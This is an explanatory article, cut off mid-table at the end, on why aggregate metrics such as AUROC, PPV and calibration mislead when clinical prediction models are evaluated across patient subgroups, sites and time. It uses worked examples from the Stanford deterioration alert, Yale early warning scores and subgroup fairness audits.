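# Why one performance number misleads for clinical prediction models in use: patient subgroups, change over time and the clinicians who use them

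## Clinical models in use and the numbers that describe them

A clinical prediction model turns patient data into a risk estimate, a diagnosis or an alert. Some are simple enough for a nurse to calculate by hand, adding points for pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure. Others apply machine learning to scans or to the whole electronic health record. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals reported using predictive models within their health record software, most often to estimate inpatients' risks.

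Developers and researchers usually describe such a model with an aggregate metric, meaning one performance figure computed over all patients, sites, periods and users. The most common is the AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. But performance depends on at least the patient group, the period and the user. An aggregate metric averages over these, weighting them by whatever mix one test set happened to contain.

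### From the record to the bedside

Stanford Hospital in California runs an alert for ward patients who may soon get much worse. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. The model comes from Epic Systems, which makes the hospital's record software. It is a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted measurements and converts the sum into a risk. Every 15 minutes it uses the latest values of 31 physiological measures to give each inpatient a score from 0 to 100.

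Someone then has to pick a threshold, the score above which the alert goes out. The Stanford team compared scores with events in 6,232 hospital stays from January to May 2020. In 152 of them (2.44%), the patient had an unplanned transfer to intensive care or needed the rapid response team, which treats deteriorating patients at the bedside. The team counted only events 6 to 18 hours after a score, because a later warning leaves little time to act. Epic's own validation did not require a gap between score and event. In the Stanford data the AUROC was 0.70, and the team set the threshold at 65.

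When a patient's score crosses 65, a flag appears beside the name in the patient list, a banner appears on the chart, and a message goes to the clinician's phone. The team hid the exact score because, with an AUROC of 0.70, they did not want anyone to assume that a patient scoring 80 was in more danger than one scoring 70. The alert instead gives the patient's chance of needing the rapid response team or intensive care in the next 6 to 18 hours as 1 in 5. The doctor or nurse checks the patient, decides whether the alert is believable, calls a short huddle, goes through a checklist and records the plan.

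Performance can be measured at each of these steps, and a good result at one does not guarantee a good result at the next. The measurements in the record may be out of date. The score may rank patients badly, or rank them well but still produce mostly false alerts at the chosen threshold. A correct alert may reach a nurse who is busy with someone else.

Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, compared patients whose highest score fell just above 65, which triggered an alert, with otherwise similar patients just below it. At the threshold, the alert was associated with a 10.4 percentage point drop in escalations (rapid response calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 20.1 points. Deaths did not change significantly. The same comparison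 showed no drop among patients whose scores the hospital had computed silently, which makes it more likely that the intervention caused the drop. The estimate is somewhat fragile, because it stops being statistically significant when the comparison includes patients more than 9 points from the threshold. Gallo and colleagues also stress that they tested the model, the alert and the huddle as a package. Nobody could have predicted the result from the model's AUROC of 0.70, which doesn't measure the effect of the huddle.

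### One table of 1,000 patients

At the threshold of 65, the Stanford team found that sensitivity and positive predictive value were both 20%. This table shows their figures scaled to 1,000 patients and rounded.

| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| No alert | 20 | 955 | 975 |
| Total | 25 | 975 | 1,000 |

The basic measures each answer a different question about these patients.

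| Measure | Question | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | How common is the outcome? | 25 of 1,000, or 2.5% |
| Sensitivity | Of the patients who deteriorated, what share got an alert? | 5 of 25, or 20% |
| Specificity | Of the patients who did not, what share got no alert? | 955 of 975, or 98% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Of the patients with an alert, what share deteriorated? | 5 of 25, or 20% |
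| AUROC | How often does a patient who deteriorates score higher than one who does not? | 0.70 |
| Calibration | Do the predicted risks match the observed rates? | Predicted 1 in 5, observed 5 of 25 |
| Net benefit | Are the correct alerts worth the false ones? | 0.0028, if nine false alerts are a fair price for one correct one |

Sensitivity and specificity are rates among patients whose outcome is known, but nobody knows the outcome when the alert goes out. PPV is the share of alerts that prove correct, so it is more useful to the nurse who receives one. Accuracy, the share of all patients the model classified correctly, is nearly useless here because it would rise from 96% to 97.5% if the alert were switched off.

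Calculating the AUROC requires the patients' scores as well as the counts. Pairing each of the 25 patients who deteriorated with each of the 975 who did not gives 24,375 pairs. The AUROC is the share of pairs in which the patient who deteriorated had the higher score, with ties counted as half, so 0.70 corresponds to about 17,000 pairs. Random ranking would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The calculation doesn't use a threshold, so the AUROC would still be 0.70 if Stanford had set the alert at 40 or at 90.

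Nor does the AUROC depend on whether the predicted risks are the right size. Suppose the alert gave a 2 in 5 chance for the same 25 patients. The ranking and all the counts would stay as they are, and clinicians would be reading double the true risk. Only a check of calibration would reveal the error. (The match in the table is guaranteed, since the team took its 1 in 5 from this same validation. The real test is the next thousand patients.)

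Net benefit puts a price on false alarms:

Net benefit = (true positives ÷ N) − (false positives ÷ N) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Here N is the number of patients and t is the lowest risk at which a clinician would consider it worth acting. A clinician who would act at a 10% risk accepts nine false alerts for each correct one, so each false alert counts one ninth as much as a correct one. The net benefit is then 5/1,000 − (20/1,000 × 1/9), or about 0.0028, which is equivalent to 2.8 correct alerts per 1,000 patients with no false ones. Alerting for nobody gives zero, and alerting for everybody gives −0.083. With t at 20%, the Stanford alerts have a net benefit of zero, and above that they do more harm than good. Net benefit assumes that alerts go out at a predicted risk of t, whereas 65 is a point on a score, so these calculations keep the alerts the same and change only the weight given to false ones.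 Even so, the value of the same 25 alerts depends on how much weight the clinicians on a particular ward give to a false one.

### The same score elsewhere

Yale New Haven Health, a hospital group in the north-eastern United States, also computed Epic's score. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) tested the score there on 362,926 hospital stays between 2019 and 2023. The score predicted deaths on the ward and transfers to intensive care within 24 hours with an AUROC of 0.808. That is well above Stanford's 0.70, but the two studies used different outcomes and time windows, so differences between the patients may explain little of the gap.

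The differences within Yale are harder to dismiss. Across its seven campuses, with the same outcome and the same window, the AUROC ran from 0.727 to 0.856. The campus at the bottom had the oldest patients and supplied 3% of the stays. The largest campus supplied 39%. The overall figure therefore sits close to the large campus's 0.814, and a complete failure at the small one would move it only a little. (The AUROC is not a plain weighted average, since it also compares patients across campuses, but size matters in much the same way.)

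A model's performance can also change over time. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, cite EuroSCORE, which predicts in-hospital deaths after heart surgery. In Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so tracking it alone would not have revealed that the model was increasingly overestimating risk.

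Clinicians affect a model's performance through the data they enter and how they respond to its output. In the same 2023 paper, 40 clinicians examined 2,407 patients with ovarian tumours. About 20% of the variation in recorded hormone therapy came from differences between the clinicians, some of whom had asked more thoroughly than others. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* that a test on stored data leaves out the behaviour of the person who decides what to do with the output. Their paper is about disaggregated evaluation, which means measuring and reporting performance separately for each subgroup. Their simplest argument for it is the example of a system that has an accuracy of 90% because it is right about all 90 people in one group and wrong about all 10 in another.

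### Why people want one number

Developers still have good reasons to want a single number. *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2022), a practical guide for engineering teams, compares two classifiers. Classifier A has a precision (another word for PPV) of 95% and a recall (sensitivity) of 90%, while classifier B has 98% and 85%. Neither is obviously better, and a team that tries dozens of ideas cannot stop to debate each pair. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 92.4% for A and 91.0% for B, so the team can choose A and move on. Ng also supports averaging accuracy over four national markets, but advises teams to change a metric quickly if it favours the wrong model.

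Swets (1988), in *Measuring the Accuracy of Diagnostic Systems*, made a more principled case for the area under the curve. He argued that it was the only available measure unaffected by how readily a reader calls a case positive or by how common the condition is, and that it put medical imaging and weather forecasting on one scale. The example of 1,000 patients shows why independence from prevalence is useful. If the prevalence doubles to 5% while sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, the PPV rises from 20% to about 34% with no change in the model. A buyer comparing PPVs from two hospitals could easily mistake a difference in prevalence for a difference in model performance.

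Health systems need comparative data to choose between early warning scores, but Edelson and colleagues complain that they choose without it. Their own comparison shows that this can lead a health system to pick a score that performs worse. On the same Yale patients, the National Early Warning Score, which needs no computer, had an AUROC of 0.829, higher than that of Epic's product. A machine-learning score named eCART had the highest AUROC, at 0.895. The comparison is still useful, but others should repeat it because Edelson is also affiliated with AgileMD, the company behind eCART.

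A pooled figure is also more precise than one for a single site or subgroup. For Epic's score, the 95% confidence interval over all the Yale stays runs from 0.802 to 0.812. At the smallest campus, with 10,130 stays, it runs from 0.741 to 0.795, about five times as wide. Hanley and McNeil gave a formula for the standard error of the AUROC in *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic*. For Stanford's 0.70, which rests on 152 events, their formula gives a confidence interval of roughly 0.65 to 0.75. Splitting those 152 events by age, sex and ward would leave very few in each group.

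A single number can also mislead if a developer picks the most flattering one after seeing the results. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) tested ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women. The AUROC was 0.91, the F1 score 0.82, the accuracy 0.79 and the Matthews correlation 0.63. A developer who chose among these after seeing them would presumably report the AUROC. Naming the measure beforehand removes that choice. The paper warns of "performance hacking" and asks researchers to publish their protocols in advance.

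This last argument supports choosing measures in advance more than it supports using only one, since a protocol can list four measures as easily as one. Fixing the measure also leaves the choice of test data open. eCART's AUROC was 0.895 at Yale, where the analysis used one random score per stay, and 0.834 in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, which used other data and counted every score.

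### The 32 measures

The ADNEX test was the worked example in a much larger review. Van Calster, Collins and their colleagues in STRATOS, an international group that writes statistical guidance, assessed 32 performance measures in five families: discrimination (ranking), calibration, overall fit, classification at a threshold, and clinical utility. Their first criterion was that a measure should be "proper", meaning that on average no wrong model can score better than the true probabilities. The second was that it should either measure only statistical performance or take full account of the consequences of errors.

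Seventeen measures met both criteria and fourteen met one. The only measure to meet neither was F1, which Ng uses to choose between A and B. F1 ignores true negatives, so in the Stanford table it would leave out the 955 patients whom the alert correctly did not flag. The ADNEX data show how an improper measure misleads. There were 23% more cancers than the model predicted. When the researchers corrected its probabilities, the proper measures improved or stayed the same, while accuracy and F1 got worse.

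The guidance asks for four items in place of one figure:

- the AUROC
- a calibration plot, which sets predicted risks against observed rates
- a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, plotted over a range of reasonable thresholds
- a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the outcome

Reports may also include sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value (PPV) as descriptive measures. The published version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), keeps the same four.

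Van Calster and colleagues defend the AUROC against the common criticism that it misleads when the outcome is rare, because it is meant to measure ranking and does so at any prevalence. But they reject the idea that any particular AUROC makes a model useful. ADNEX is an example. It had an AUROC of 0.91 and, at a threshold of 10%, a net benefit of 0.44. By the same counts, giving every woman the more extensive operation would have had a net benefit of 0.43, because nearly half of them had cancer. Compared with operating on everyone this way, using ADNEX gained the equivalent of about 14 extra correct decisions per 1,000 women.

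The guidance also recommends basing thresholds on medical reasoning about the harm of each kind of error. Clinicians from several countries considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable for ADNEX, which means accepting 19 false positives for each cancer found at 5% and 1.5 at 40%. Stanford chose a threshold of 65 because it maximised PPV and sensitivity, the kind of statistical reason the guidance advises against.

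Published studies often leave out calibration plots and decision curves, which plot net benefit. *Mortality Risk Prediction Models for People With Kidney Failure*, a review of 50 studies, found that 41 reported discrimination, 24 included a calibration plot and one included a decision curve.

A hospital could follow the guidance in full and still report only aggregate results, because all four recommended items can be computed over all patients at once. Van Calster and colleagues show separate calibration plots for ADNEX by menopausal status, but as a check outside the core set. They describe how to handle differences between places and periods as a matter of debate.

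## The mathematics of averages over unlike patients

How much a failure in one group shows up in an aggregate metric depends on how that metric weights the groups. Accuracy is the simplest case. Pooled accuracy is a weighted mean, in which each group counts in proportion to its size:

Pooled accuracy = sum over groups of (share of patients in the group × accuracy in the group)

The smallest of Yale's seven campuses supplied 3% of the stays. If a model were right about 90% of patients at every campus and its accuracy then fell to 50% at the smallest one, its pooled accuracy would fall only from 90% to 88.8%.

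### Each metric counts different patients

Sensitivity and specificity are also weighted means, but sensitivity weights each group by its share of the cases (patients with the outcome), and specificity by its share of the non-cases.

A pooled average can hide poor performance in a large group as easily as in a small one. In a hypothetical population of 10,000 patients, group A has 90 cases and 8,910 non-cases (1% prevalence), and group B has 200 cases and 800 non-cases (20% prevalence). Group B makes up 10% of the patients and 8% of the non-cases but 69% of the cases, so it has little effect on pooled accuracy or specificity but largely determines pooled sensitivity. An alert that caught 90% of the cases in B and only 40% in A would have a pooled sensitivity of 74%, even though nine in ten patients are in group A, where it misses most cases.

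PPV weights each group by its share of the flagged patients. The formula behind its rise with prevalence is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. Among 1,000 patients at a prevalence of 10%, it flags 80 of the 100 cases and 90 of the 900 non-cases, so its PPV is 80 out of 170, or 47%. At a prevalence of 1%, it flags 8 of the 10 cases and 99 of the 990 non-cases, so its PPV is 8 out of 107, or 7%. A nurse gets about one false alert for each correct one at the higher prevalence and about twelve at the lower. Yet accuracy is slightly higher at the lower prevalence, at 89.9% compared with 89.0%.

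This is why *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), an audit of clinical models, separates accuracy, which depends on prevalence, from sensitivity, specificity and AUROC, which do not. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for testing models by subgroup, identifies the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve as also dependent on prevalence.

However, sensitivity and specificity are independent of prevalence only if the distribution of scores among cases is the same in both groups, and likewise among non-cases. A clinic that sees milder disease may have lower prevalence, and the model may also have lower sensitivity there because mild cases are harder to detect.

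### The AUROC counts pairs

The AUROC behaves differently because the two patients in a pair can come from different groups.

The pooled formula takes three steps to derive. Draw one case and one non-case at random from all the patients. The case comes from group a with a probability equal to that group's share of all cases, and the non-case comes from group b with a probability equal to that group's share of all non-cases. The two draws are independent, so the probability of getting that particular combination is the product of the two shares. Multiplying it by the chance that the case has the higher score, and adding up over every combination, gives:

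Pooled AUROC = sum over all a and b of (share of cases in a) × (share of non-cases in b) × AUROC(a, b)

Here AUROC(a, b) is the probability that a case from group a scores higher than a non-case from group b. When a and b are the same group, it is that group's ordinary AUROC. Kallus and Zhou (2019) state this result for any number of groups in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*.

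Now give groups A and B some scores. The AUROC is 0.70 inside each group. It is 0.95 for B cases against A non-cases and 0.28 for A cases against B non-cases. (These values fit together. They arise when scores follow bell curves of equal width, with cases averaging 0.74 standard deviations above non-cases in the same group and everyone in B scoring 1.58 standard deviations higher than their counterparts in A.)

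| Case from | Non-case from | Pairs | Share of pairs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 801,900 | 28.5% | 0.70 |
| B | B | 160,000 | 5.7% | 0.70 |
| B | A | 1,782,000 | 63.3% | 0.95 |
| A | B | 72,000 | 2.6% | 0.28 |
| All | All | 2,815,900 | 100% | 0.85 |

The pooled AUROC is about 0.85, higher than in either group, because only about a third of the pairs compare patients within a group. Nearly two thirds compare a B case with an A non-case, and these are easy to rank because almost everyone in B has a higher score. Tests of one widely used sepsis model show the same pattern.

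Much of the 0.85 comes from telling the groups apart. A label that gave everyone in B a high score and everyone in A a low one couldn't rank patients within a group, so its AUROC there would be 0.50, but its pooled AUROC would still be 0.80. A shift between groups can also lower the pooled AUROC. If everyone in B scored 1.58 standard deviations lower than their counterparts in A, the AUROC within each group would still be 0.70, but the pooled figure would be 0.44, which is worse than random.

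The figure of 0.85 is still correct, and it is relevant to a response team that has to choose among patients across the whole hospital. That team does face mixed pairs, and the model helps it to look in group B first. A nurse who works only with group B patients already knows that they are at high risk, so the relevant figure for that nurse is 0.70.

### Which metrics subgroup results can rebuild

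Statisticians call a measure collapsible if its value in the whole population is a weighted average of its values in the subgroups. The term comes from work on treatment effects, where some common measures lack this property. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) gives an invented example of a drug with an odds ratio of 0.166 in men and 0.167 in women. The odds ratio for both sexes together is 0.26, so the drug looks weaker overall than in either sex. According to the paper, this can happen without any confounding, because it follows from the arithmetic of odds. The risk difference, which is one rate minus another, is collapsible.

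The same definition sorts the performance metrics for prediction models.

| Metric | Weight for each group | Can subgroup values rebuild it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of patients | Yes |
| Sensitivity | Share of cases | Yes |
| Specificity | Share of non-cases | Yes |
| PPV | Share of flagged patients | Yes |
| Net benefit, at a fixed threshold and harm weight | Share of patients | Yes |
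| Average predicted risk minus observed rate | Share of patients | Yes, but opposite errors cancel |
| Expected calibration error | None works in general | No |
| AUROC | None works in general | No, it also needs the pairs across groups |

If a metric is collapsible, its pooled value must lie between its values in the worst and best groups. AUROC is not collapsible, because two groups that each have an AUROC of 0.70 can have a pooled AUROC of 0.85. A pooled AUROC of 0.85 therefore does not mean that at least one group has an AUROC that high.

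Because sensitivity is collapsible, a hospital with a different mix of patients can estimate its own sensitivity by weighting the published value for each group by that group's share of the hospital's cases, provided that the published values hold there. To estimate PPV this way, it would need to know how many of its patients the model flags in each group. Published subgroup AUROCs are not enough to estimate the hospital's overall AUROC, however large the samples.

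Calibration errors can cancel when patients are pooled. Suppose a model gives everyone a risk of 20%, but the true rate is 10% in one half of the patients and 30% in the other. The average predicted risk matches the observed rate in the pooled data, even though the model is off by 10 percentage points for every patient. Expected calibration error sorts patients into bins by predicted risk and averages the absolute gaps between predictions and outcomes. In this example it is 10 points in each half and zero overall. *KAISEN* (2026), a pipeline for auditing clinical risk models, therefore computes it separately for each group. It also computes the maximum error in any bin, since an average over bins can hide a large error in one of them. In small groups, chance moves the observed rates away from the predictions, and absolute gaps can't cancel, so the measured error tends to rise as the group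 shrinks. *meval* warns against comparing subgroups on a calibration metric whose value changes with the size of the test sample.

### Ranking patients across groups

Auditors usually compute the AUROC separately within each group. *KAISEN* does this and reports the difference between groups, and *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* compares each group's AUROC with that of everyone outside it. *Model-based metrics* (2021), a paper on estimating subgroup performance, defines a group's AUROC using only pairs in which both patients belong to that group.

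In the worked example, such an audit would find an AUROC of 0.70 in both A and B, and so no disparity. Yet if the hospital uses one threshold for everyone, cases in A are much less likely to get an alert than cases in B. Kallus and Zhou proposed the cross-group AUROC, or xAUC, to detect this. The xAUC is AUROC(a, b) from the formula above when a and b are different groups. The disparity is the difference between AUROC(a, b) and AUROC(b, a), which here is 0.95 − 0.28 = 0.67.

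Kallus and Zhou compared rankings within and between the sexes using data from the Framingham heart study. Their logistic regression predicted ten-year coronary risk for 4,658 people, and its AUROC within each sex was 0.768. But men who developed the disease ranked above women who did not 79.5% of the time, while women who developed it ranked above men who did not only 73.7% of the time. When they repeated the analysis with an algorithm that optimises ranking directly, all the figures rose a little but the gap remained, at 82.2% against 76.1%, so the choice of logistic regression doesn't explain it.

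They also defined a version of the AUROC that compares one group's cases with the non-cases from every group. For Framingham it is 0.785 for men and 0.756 for women, and in the worked example it is 0.67 for A and 0.93 for B. These values do average to the pooled AUROC when each group is weighted by its share of the cases, so auditors can use them to break the pooled figure down by group.

With many groups, the full set of cross-group values becomes hard to read, since even five groups produce 25 numbers. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, proposed a group-level AUROC that gives one number per group. It uses every pair of a case and a non-case in which at least one of the two patients belongs to the group. They also defined a group-level concordance index. The concordance index is similar to the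 AUROC but applies to outcomes that happen over time, and it measures how often the patient who has the event earlier also has the higher predicted risk.

They applied both to PREVENT, an equation from the American Heart Association that estimates the ten-year risk of heart attack, stroke and related disease. Of the 166,088 people in the test set, 2,934 (1.8%) had an event.

| Group | AUROC within group | Group-level AUROC | Concordance within group | Group-level concordance |
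|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.781 | 0.710 | 0.779 | 0.841 |
| Not Hispanic or Latino | 0.777 | 0.785 | 0.789 | 0.775 |
| Asian | 0.785 | 0.710 | 0.769 | 0.840 |
| Black | 0.772 | 0.790 | 0.777 | 0.765 |
| White | 0.773 | 0.789 | 0.776 | 0.767 |
| Public insurance | 0.676 | 0.825 | 0.683 | 0.630 |

The within-group AUROC differed by only 0.004 between Hispanic and non-Hispanic people, while the group-level AUROC differed by 0.075. Wang and colleagues conclude that the usual breakdown missed real differences in how PREVENT ranks people from different groups against each other.

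That much seems right, but the two group-level measures rank the groups in opposite orders. By AUROC, PREVENT does worst for Hispanic and Asian people and best for people with public insurance, while the concordance index reverses that order. The within-group versions of the two measures agree to within 0.02, as one would expect when the outcome is rare, so the reversal comes entirely from pairs of people from different groups. Wang and colleagues call the two patterns "related but not identical" but do not explain the reversal in their discussion. Until someone explains it, a health system would be unwise to use either measure alone to decide which patients PREVENT serves badly.

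The group-level AUROC can also hide poor performance in a group. In the worked example, it is 0.86 for group A and 0.91 for group B, so A looks well served even though its cases outrank only 67% of non-cases. This happens because A's non-cases are easy to rank below B's cases, and the metric counts those pairs in A's favour. Wang and colleagues present this symmetry as an advantage because it keeps the metric simple. They acknowledge that the metric does not measure calibration, that its estimates are very uncertain for small groups and that they have yet to work out its statistical theory.

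A low cross-group AUROC doesn't always mean the model is wrong, either. Group B has 20 times the prevalence of group A, so correct risks would separate the groups even more than the scores in the example do. With the same ability to rank patients within each group, a typical case in A would have a correct risk of about 1.3%, and a typical non-case in B about 16%. Giving everyone the correct risk would improve the model and raise the pooled AUROC to 0.87, but it would also widen the disparity, because the AUROC for A cases against B non-cases would fall from 0.28 to below 0.01. Kallus and Zhou found their largest gap in a reoffending score that was well calibrated in both racial groups.

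### Why the best possible model performs unequally

That example illustrates a general objection to taking performance breakdowns by group at face value. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) examined what such a breakdown would look like for a perfect model, meaning one that returns the true probability of the outcome given all its inputs. More data or computing could not improve such a model without new inputs. They considered several ways groups can differ and found that a perfect model does not guarantee equal performance across groups in any of them.

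Under covariate shift, the groups have different mixes of patients, but patients with the same findings have the same risk in every group. Suppose one blood test captures everything relevant. Patients with a normal result have a 5% risk and patients with an abnormal result have a 40% risk, whatever their age. The model reports exactly those risks, and the hospital sends an alert for every abnormal result. The result is abnormal in 200 of 1,000 younger patients and 800 of 1,000 older patients.

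| | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 120 | 330 |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 97% |
| Specificity | 86% | 28% |
| PPV | 40% | 40% |
| Accuracy | 84% | 51% |
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Calibration | Perfect | Perfect |

Every risk the model reports is correct, but an auditor who saw only the accuracy and the AUROC would probably conclude that it fails older patients. Most older patients have the same abnormal result, so the test can't separate them, and many get an alert without having the outcome. The same thing happens between hospitals. van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues attribute changes in AUROC from one validation to the next to differences in patients, standards of care and predictor definitions, as well as faults in the model itself, in *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models*.

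The PPV calculation is an example of label shift, in which the outcome is more common in one group but cases look alike in both groups, and so do non-cases. A model that doesn't use group membership then has the same sensitivity, specificity and AUROC in both groups, but different PPVs. It is also miscalibrated, because the same findings should imply a higher risk in the group where the outcome is more common. The developer can fix the calibration by adding group membership as an input. But this raises scores in one group and lowers them in the other, so sensitivities at a shared threshold are no longer equal, and that difference would count against the model in a simple audit even though its predictions have improved.

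Pfohl and colleagues describe two more ways that groups can differ. In outcome shift, patients with identical records have different risks depending on their group, because the groups differ in something unrecorded. In presentation shift, the outcome is equally common in both groups but shows up differently in their records. In both cases, a model that doesn't use group membership is miscalibrated for subgroups, and adding it helps. Even then, sensitivity and specificity generally differ between the groups.

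Their simulations, which trained each model on 50,000 records and tested it on 20,000, mostly matched the theory. Adding group membership generally improved the predictions, except under covariate shift, where it adds no information, and in a case where the findings already revealed the group. Sensitivity and specificity often moved in opposite directions, so either one alone could have made the better model look worse. Net benefit improved along with the predictions.

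In the blood test example, the hospital could equalise sensitivity between the age groups by withholding alerts for some older patients with a 40% risk, or by issuing alerts for younger patients with a 5% risk. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, from THIS Institute in Cambridge, argues that fairness methods often worsen performance for the group that a model served well without improving it for the other. It proposes measuring the clinical benefit to each subgroup instead.

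For a clinician who would act at a 20% risk, the net benefit of the blood test alerts is 0.05 for younger patients and 0.20 for older ones. These figures also differ, partly because there are more cases to find among older patients. It is more useful to compare the model with what the hospital would do without it. The best alternative is to alert for nobody in the younger group (net benefit zero) and for everybody in the older group (net benefit about 0.16). The model improves on these alternatives by 0.05 for younger patients and nearly 0.04 for older ones, so both groups gain by similar amounts.

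### Comparing like with like

Pfohl and colleagues recommend that auditors keep breakdowns by group and add a second comparison that controls for known differences between the groups. This is similar to how epidemiologists adjust for age when they compare death rates in two towns.

The auditor chooses a variable to control for, then weights each person in the whole population so that the variable has the same distribution as in the group. People whose values are more common in the group than in the population get higher weights. The auditor computes the metric in the weighted population and subtracts it from the group's result. If the difference is about zero, the variable accounts for the gap between the group and the population.

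In the blood test example, the model is right about 95% of patients with a normal result and 40% of patients with an abnormal one. Weighting the population to the younger group's mix of results gives 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 40%, or 84%, which is the younger group's accuracy. Weighting to the older group's mix gives 51%, which is the older group's accuracy. The difference in blood test results therefore accounts for the whole gap in accuracy between the two groups.

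The procedure also works as a conditional independence test, which asks whether group membership still matters once something else is fixed. What it tests depends on the control variable:

- Controlling for the patient's recorded findings tests whether people with the same findings have the same risk in every group, provided that the model uses only those findings.
- Controlling for the outcome tests whether cases in different groups get the same scores, and whether non-cases do.
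- Controlling for the model's score tests whether people with the same score have the same observed risk in every group, which amounts to comparing calibration curves.

Pfohl and colleagues tried this on Californian census data from 2013 to 2018, with groups defined by race and ethnicity. Differences in recorded characteristics explained much of the variation in performance between groups for predicting who earned more than $50,000, but generally not for predicting who had public health insurance. In the insurance task, adding race and ethnicity improved the predictions for nearly every group. The method can therefore distinguish two situations that look alike when performance is simply broken down by group. But neither task is clinical, and medical records have problems that a census file largely avoids, such as tests that doctors order only for some patients.

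The method can wrongly attribute a bad model's failures to the mix of patients, a serious weakness that Pfohl and colleagues point out themselves. If the blood test model were reversed, so that it alerted for normal results and not for abnormal ones, it would be right about 5% of patients with a normal result and 60% of those with an abnormal one. Its accuracy would be 16% in the younger group and 49% in the older group. Weighting by test result would reproduce both figures exactly, so the comparison would attribute the whole gap to the mix of patients, even though the model is terrible. More realistically, a developer may have fitted a model badly to a kind of patient that is common in one group and rare in the training data. Controlling for the findings would hide that too. A controlled comparison is therefore safest when reported with the raw subgroup results and a check of whether a better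 model is possible.

### When the records leave patients out

All of this assumes that the data represent the patients the hospital will use the model on. Selection bias violates that assumption, and the size of the resulting error depends on what determines whether a patient gets into the data.

If a patient's inclusion in the data depends only on recorded findings or group membership, a perfect model that uses both still gives correct risks for everyone. For example, the data may contain too few older patients, but the relationship between findings and outcomes is the same in those included as in older patients overall. Average performance can still differ between the data and the full population because the mix of patients differs.

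If inclusion depends only on the outcome, the model's risks are wrong for everyone and in the same way in each group, but the errors can differ between groups if inclusion also depends on the findings or group membership.

This effect can be large. In one simulation by Pfohl and colleagues, non-cases entered the data with a probability of 80% in both groups, but cases entered with a probability of 50% in the first group and 25% in the second. Patients whose true risk is 20% would then have an observed risk of about 14% in the first group and 7% in the second. A model that learned these rates perfectly would understate the risk in both groups, and much more in the second.

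An audit of the same stored data would find nothing wrong, since the predictions would match the recorded outcomes in both groups. The controlled comparisons would miss the problem for the same reason. Something like this could happen if deteriorating patients often move to another hospital and drop out of the dataset, and if those in one group move more often than those in the other. Detecting it requires knowing how patients leave the records, or following up a sample of those who left.

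### How to read a gap

A gap in performance affects patients even when the model is perfect given its input. In the blood test example, 480 of the 670 older patients without the outcome get a false alert. If each alert leads to an invasive procedure, the hospital may reasonably decide to use the model differently, or not at all, for older patients.

A lower AUROC in one group could come from a narrower range of risks, poor fitting or unreliable recording of the outcome, and each calls for a different response. Poor calibration within a group is stronger evidence against the model than a lower AUROC. In representative data with correctly recorded outcomes, it means that a better model exists, at least if that model may use group membership. Good calibration is weaker evidence in the model's favour, because a model that gives everyone in a group the group's average risk is perfectly calibrated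 there but can't separate higher-risk members from lower-risk ones.

Equal results across groups can also mislead. The AUROC was 0.70 in both A and B, yet a shared threshold favoured cases in B. Biased records can also make a model look equally well calibrated in groups even when it understates their risks by different amounts.

Sometimes a model can't be fixed without collecting new data. According to THIS Institute's account of the COAG study of blood-thinning drugs, some dosing tools that used genetic information worked well for people of European ancestry but left out important variants common in African Americans. Someone had to measure those variants, because reweighting the results or moving a threshold would not have supplied the missing information.

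## Audits of stored patient data by subgroup

The easiest way to find out whether a model works worse for some patients than others is to test it on patients whose outcomes are already known. Auditors run the model on archived records or images that it was not trained on. They compare each output with the diagnosis or outcome in the archive, sort the patients into groups and count the errors in each group. The test does not affect anyone's care, and one audit can cover hundreds of thousands of images. In most of the audits below, the researchers also trained the model themselves, so the results apply more to a type of model than to any product a hospital could buy.

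### Subgroups that nobody had labelled

Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, gave the name "hidden stratification" to poor performance in an unlabelled subset of patients. Medical datasets tend to have coarse labels. "Lung cancer", for example, covers several kinds of tumour that look different on a scan, and a model's overall sensitivity mostly reflects the common ones.

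They first showed the effect on ordinary photographs, where they knew every subgroup. They trained a model to recognise broad classes such as marine mammals, then trained it again after removing three quarters of the dolphin pictures. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on marine mammals overall and by 14 on dolphins.

They then tested models on three sets of X-rays.

| Task | Measure | Overall | Best subgroup shown | Worst subgroup shown |
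|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fracture | Sensitivity | 98% | 100% (moderately displaced or comminuted fractures) | 90% (subtle fractures) |
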